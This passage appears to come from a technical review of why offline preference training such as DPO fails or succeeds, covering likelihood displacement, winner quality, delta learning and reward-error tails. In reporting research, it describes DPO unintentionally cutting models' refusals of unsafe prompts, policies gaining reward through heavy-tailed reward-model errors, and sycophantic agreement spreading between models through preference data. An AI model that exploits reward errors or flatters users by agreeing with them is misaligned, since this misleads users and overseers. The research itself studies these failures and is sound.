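After one pass, χPO's advantage over DPO was 0.7 points at $\beta = 0.05$ and 36 points at $\beta = 0.005$, where the target lies further from the data. WPO corrects for mismatch between the policy and the data, so its advantage should shrink when the model's own answers are added. It shrank from 5.6 points to 1.6 for Llama but rose slightly, from 3.8 to 4.1, for Mistral.

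HyPO's penalty, WPO's weights and the importance weights are computed from only the model, the reference policy and the responses. Because they don't use the reward, they can't measure how far the target policy is from the data. A direct test would hold $\beta$ fixed, estimate this distance for many datasets before training, and tune the learning rate and stopping point as carefully for plain DPO as for the correction. The estimate would have predictive value if plain DPO failed, and the correction helped most, on the datasets with the largest estimated distances.

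## Other predictors of failure and cases where distant data work

Offline training can fail on response pairs the model wrote itself and succeed on pairs from much weaker models. The distance from target to data does not easily explain either result, so several research groups have looked for other predictors. Some are properties of a pair, such as how similar its two responses are, and others are properties of the task or of the errors in the reward.

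### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss falls whenever the gap between the probabilities of the winning and losing responses grows, even if both become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the winner's probability likelihood displacement. This is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good responses, but they call it catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

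They produced the catastrophic kind by training on a single prompt, a statement that the model had to agree or disagree with in one token. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. Training on answers with opposite meanings, such as "Yes" over "No", mostly moved probability to harmless variants such as "yes". The effect doesn't depend on long responses or conflicts between prompts, since this setup had neither. It also appeared in models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning and with IPO, so it doesn't depend on the DPO loss.

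The cause is how a language model scores tokens. The model turns the prompt into a vector and compares it with a fixed vector for each token. A DPO step moves the prompt's vector along the winner's vector minus the loser's, so whatever the two have in common cancels. Suppose each token vector has a single component that measures agreement, with "Never" at $-2$, "No" at $-1$ and "Yes" at $+1$. If "No" is the winner and "Never" the loser, the difference is $+1$, so a step of size 1 raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers those of "No" and "Never" by 1 and 2. A model that started with 85 percent "No", 10 percent "Yes" and 5 percent "Never" now gives 53 percent "No", 46 percent "Yes" and 1 percent "Never". The loss improves because "No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never" instead of 17 times.

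### A score for similar pairs

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let $h^+_k$ be the model's internal vector just before token $k$ of the winning response, and $h^-_k$ the same for the losing one. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\ \sum_k h^-_k \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^+_k \Big\|^2 .$$

The first term is large when the model represents the two responses similarly, and the second subtracts the preferred response's similarity to itself. The theory implies a higher score leads to more displacement. Computing the score takes one pass over the dataset with the model before training.

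To test this, they sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took five groups of 512 pairs from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a fresh copy of the model on each group. For each of three models, ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. A random ranking would match one time in 120. The winners became more likely after training on the lowest group and much less likely after training on the highest. Two simpler measures of similarity, one based on the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, barely predicted displacement.

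This score is closer to a forecast than the correlations with drift are, because a developer can compute it before the first update. However, it predicts displacement, which Razin and colleagues think is often harmless in ordinary instruction following. Length may also explain part of its success, since the losing response tends to be longer in pairs with high scores.

The same paper describes a case where displacement did serious harm. The experiment was meant to make two moderately safe models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more of the unsafe prompts in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. Each model answered every prompt twice, and a judge model ranked refusals above other answers. In more than 70 percent of the pairs, both answers were refusals, and a small preference model chose between them. DPO on these pairs instead lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4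 to 33.4 percent for Llama and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

Neither target-data distance nor data-model mismatch would have predicted this failure. The model wrote the data, so mismatch started at zero. If we sort responses only into refusals and other answers, a target that always refused would do so only 1.3 times as often as the data, a KL divergence of 0.3. The distance could be larger if we measured it over individual refusals, because the preference model favours some wordings over others, but a preference among refusals doesn't explain why the model began to comply.

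Razin and colleagues then trained on SORRY-Bench's "gold" responses, which came from a range of other models and carried human labels. These data were off-policy, yet they caused neither displacement nor a drop in refusals. Training on the original pairs with an added supervised loss also prevented the drop. Training on only the 5 percent of original pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores worked better. It raised the refusal rate, so the benefit can't have come only from training on less data.

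### Suppression of the losing response

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, blame displacement on an imbalance between the two halves of the DPO loss. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the current probabilities of the winner and the loser, the gradients with respect to them satisfy

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_l}\Big/\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_w} = -\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}.$$

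If the model gives the winning response a probability of 10 percent and the losing response 0.1 percent, the gradient for the loser is 100 times as large. Yan and colleagues argue that training therefore eventually does little except make losers less likely. Since winners and losers share many words, winners then become less likely too, and the probability they lose spreads to responses outside the data. Off-policy losers start out improbable, so training on them should reach this stage sooner.

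The imbalance in DPO's gradients appears only when they are taken with respect to probabilities. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so its gradients with respect to those are equal and opposite. Yan and colleagues contrast DPO with reward models, whose gradients they find balanced, but a reward corresponds to a log-probability in DPO, not a probability, so the comparison mixes different quantities. The formula alone therefore doesn't explain why preferred responses become less likely, but the overlap between the preferred and rejected responses, which Razin and colleagues measure, does.

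Their experiments on mathematics are more informative. They trained two Baichuan2 models with four combinations of sources. For on-policy pairs, GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight answers by the model. The off-policy winners were the problems' textbook solutions, and the off-policy losers came from Qwen1.5-7B. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks, averaged over two test sets.

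| Winner and loser | 13 billion parameters | 33 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Own answer over own answer | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Textbook solution over own answer | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Own answer over Qwen's | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Textbook solution over Qwen's | 26.8 | 46.6 |

With fully off-policy data, the smaller model ended 5.4 points below its starting score, while the larger one gained 2.1 points and nearly matched the on-policy run. A distance computed only from the dataset and the true reward would be the same for both runs, although each model has its own target policy. Yan and colleagues conclude that off-policy data degrade DPO, which fits the smaller model's result much better than the larger one's.

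On-policy pairs worked best here but caused the damage in the refusal experiment, probably because the chosen and rejected answers differed more in these pairs. Yan and colleagues paired the best and worst of eight answers and discarded prompts where all the answers were good or all were bad. In the refusal experiment, most pairs consisted of two refusals.

### The quality of the preferred response

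The experiments that changed the source of the data could not separate distance from quality. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the winner largely determines how well DPO works. They start from what DPO learns when winners and losers come independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. With unlimited data, the trained policy is

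$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

This holds whether or not the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. The logarithm of $\pi_w/\pi_l$ replaces the reward, so if the two sources differ for reasons unrelated to quality, DPO's target is a policy other than $\pi^*$. The distance from $\pi^*$ to the data may therefore be irrelevant for recipes that take all winners from one model and all losers from another.

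To test the role of response quality, Pan and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model from which Tülu 3 8B starts its preference training on pairs of better and worse responses. A reward model ranked five responses to each prompt. Before this training, the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 12.7. On UltraFeedback prompts, when the winner in each pair was always the best response, the win rate after training was between 33.6 and 36.5 regardless of the loser's quality. When the loser was always the worst response, the win rate was higher the better the winner was, ranging from 25.8 to 36.5.

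Improving the preferred response in a pair also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected one, so the experimenters varied the two factors separately. Better preferred responses with a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points, while a wider gap with identical preferred responses added only 0.8 to 1.4.

The benefit of on-policy data also depended on the quality of the winners. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10 percent of pairs whose losers came from the model itself, the win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with good winners but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with weak ones. Raising the share to 20 percent brought no further gain. With good winners, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about two points.

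Low-quality winners could also make the model worse at some tasks. A model trained on about 4,600 Open Assistant prompts, with low-quality winners and even worse losers, dropped from 74.3 to 66.5 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 12.7 to 15.2, so the run failed on only one of the two tests.

Pan and colleagues also prove that a gradient step can't change the probability of a good response that is missing from the data. This would make coverage decisive, but the proof doesn't account for the weights that responses share. In the experiment with "No" and "Never", "Yes" gained probability although it appeared in no pair.

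### The gap between judging and writing

Song and colleagues attribute much of online training's advantage over offline training to coverage. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) offers another explanation, that judging a summary is simpler than writing one.

The paper first proves that fitting a reward model and optimizing against it gives the same policy as DPO, provided that the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy and that training finds the optimum. The policy's own samples also add no new human judgement.

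In practice there was a clear gap. The experimenters trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO loss and the same settings in every run. For the online runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and a reward model trained on the same comparisons picked the best and worst. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports these win rates against human summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge.

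| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO after offline DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

The proposed explanation is that neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complex ones, so a reward model can find a simple rule that fits the comparisons. Optimizing against this rule would then limit the search to policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas DPO has to search among all policies. In support of this, reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size.

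If this is right, the online advantage should vanish on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. The experimenters tested two such tasks. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, and its win rate was 21.9 after offline DPO and 23.2 after a further online round. In the second, the model wrote full-length summaries and was rewarded for overlap with a human summary it never saw. A perfect judge would have to know that summary, and could then easily write it down. The overlap score was 0.354 after offline training and 0.352 after the online round.

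Coverage could also explain the two-word result. Far fewer two-word summaries are possible than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. The second task doesn't have this problem, but a reward model can hardly learn to predict overlap with an unseen text. Online training against a poor reward model would not help under either explanation.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* accepts that coverage contributes to the gap between offline and online methods but argues that it can't fully explain it. Adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO, as Song and colleagues do, doesn't fully close the gap. The gap also persisted when all the comparisons came from the fine-tuned model that served as the reference policy. The paper's own explanation, based on how hard responses are to judge and to write, predicts which tasks offline training will lag on, but nobody has a way to measure those difficulties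 in advance. It also doesn't predict that an offline run will end below its starting point.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Whether low drift is a sign of safety, as developers often assume, depends on how the reward's errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with size, a policy can reach any measured reward with almost no drift and be no better than the starting model. Suppose one in 100 million of the starting model's responses is of ordinary quality but has a reward that is 10,000 too high. A policy that gives such responses one time in 1,000 raises its mean measured reward by 10, at a KL divergence of only 0.01. Its other answers are unchanged, so true quality is the same. If the errors instead followed an exponential distribution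 with a mean of 1, raising the mean by 10 would take a KL divergence of at least 7.6. The first case would still be detectable from the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for the same response, which is 100,000.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts and searching for token sequences with extreme rewards. The distributions mostly looked light-tailed, and the extreme sequences were far too improbable to exploit without large drift. Heavy tails are therefore a reason not to treat small drift as a guarantee, but there is little evidence that they have caused failures so far, and clipping the reward removes the problem.

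### Learning from two weak responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest evidence that poor data can work. It proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when both are worse than what the model already writes.

Their simplest test counted bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 per answer. Supervised training on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4, but DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. Reversing the preference gave an average of 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left the average almost unchanged. As in the length tasks of Tajwar and colleagues, the model extrapolated a simple rule far beyond the data. The same ability can also ruin a model if the rule holds only up to a point, as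 it does with headings.

The formula from Pan and colleagues shows how this can happen. Suppose a model apologizes in 10 percent of its emails, the source of the winners in 5 percent and the source of the losers in 3 percent. Both sources are worse than the model, but apologies are more common among the winners than the losers. At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises the ratio of the winners' rate to the losers' rate to the tenth power. With unlimited data, the trained model apologizes in 96 percent of its emails.

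Geng and colleagues then tested real preference data on the fine-tuned Tülu 3 model. They describe the original Tülu 3 dataset as built from 271,000 prompts and responses from strong models such as Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. They kept the prompts but replaced each pair of responses with one from a small model and one from an even smaller model, always treating the larger model's response as the winner. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

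| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the winners | Tülu 3 8B after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Several strong models | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |

All three weak datasets improved the model, and the best one improved it as much as the original data did, even though GPT-4o rated its winning responses 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for those in the original. At a small $\beta$, the weaker data are probably further from the target, though Geng and colleagues did not measure the distance.

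Geng and colleagues then trained on response pairs from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. The final score rose with the difference between the two responses' ratings, up to a difference of about 0.55 points, and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fit the same curve. Only two pairings made the model worse, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, even though their winning responses came from the strongest of the seven models. In both runs, the winning and losing responses became less likely. Geng and colleagues suggest that when both responses are much better than the model's own, DPO teaches it to avoid good behaviour. Tang and colleagues had what looks like a similar problem with pairs from a single strong policy.

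Target-data distance does not easily explain these two runs, because the failures probably had some of the data closest to the target. A simple rule about the winner's quality does not easily explain them either. Geng and colleagues found that better winners stopped helping much once they were as good as the model, while Pan and colleagues, with the same starting model, found large gains. The choice of test may explain some of the disagreement, since Pan and colleagues saw their largest gains on AlpacaEval and smaller ones on school mathematics. Pan and colleagues' narrowest quality gaps may also have been wide enough that the size of the gap no longer mattered, but this is hard to check because the two groups used different rating scales.

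Geng and colleagues prove a version of their claim for simple classifiers. Each classifier is a direction in space, and it is more accurate the closer it is to the true direction. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. The difference between the teachers points partly towards the true direction, however bad both are, but it also contains their errors. In many dimensions, these errors are almost always nearly perpendicular to the student's, so they seldom make the student's mistakes worse. For example, if the student's alignment with the true direction is 0.9 and the teachers' are 0.5 and 0.3, the useful signal is 0.038 and the typical noise is about 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. The signal is more than twice the noise with 1,000 dimensions but smaller than the noise with 50. Language models trained on much the same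 text probably share many errors, so the theorem is less reassuring for them.

### Preference data in released models

Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 apply this idea at scale, using pairs from two Qwen models of very different sizes. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further supervised training on reasoning by Qwen3 32B made the fine-tuned Olmo 3 Think model worse. Pairing the same text with much poorer responses and training with DPO improved the model's reasoning. The Qwen3 32B text was off-policy in both cases, so being off-policy can't by itself explain the harm from supervised training. Smaller tests by Geng and colleagues agree, finding that training a model to imitate weak responses hurt it, while training it to prefer them to weaker ones helped.

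A released model shows that a recipe can work, but testing whether data closer to the target would have worked less well takes a second run with the same starting model, prompts and tuning. Developers also try many mixtures and learning rates and release the model that did best, so released models include few failures from which to estimate a threshold. The comparison by Geng and colleagues is more useful because it changes the responses and keeps the prompts and starting model fixed, although the data still differ in quality, contrast and source at the same time.

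Later work suggests that the recipe doesn't carry over to every model. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which started with an average of 40.2 over seven benchmarks. Pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B added 0.2 points, as did pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B. The preference mixture built for a small OLMo 2 model added 3.2. The 32B and 0.6B models presumably differ greatly in quality, so a large quality difference isn't enough to produce a large gain. The paper also trained the OLMo model for which the mixture was designed, and concluded that the mixture's advantage didn't come from a better fit between model and dataset. It may come from variety, as in the experiments by Sun and colleagues, where Zephyr at first learned more from many sources than from one.

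Average benchmark scores can also miss side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a tendency to agree with users can pass from one model to another through preference pairs on neutral topics. The models tested include a Tülu 3 model retrained on delta-learning data. The formula from Pan and colleagues implies that if the sources of the chosen and rejected responses differ in how readily they agree with users, DPO can amplify that difference along with the difference in quality.

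Offline training has also worked for agents that search the web over many steps. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 recorded searches by stronger models and then ran DPO on 21,000 pairs. DPO improved the score on all six benchmarks by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The largest gain, on the 103-question text-only version of GAIA, amounts to four more correct answers.

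OffSeeker trained on a fixed dataset, but its reference policy generated the data, so it doesn't count as a success with distant data. The reference policy, a fine-tuned model, made several attempts at each task. A strong model scored them, and the two best attempts were preferred over the two worst. On a Chinese-language search benchmark, OffSeeker scored 26.6. Two agents trained online scored 25.5 (WebSailor-32B, four times its size) and 31.8 (WebExplorer-8B, the same size). The three agents come from different teams and differ in their training tasks and demonstrations, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of training offline.
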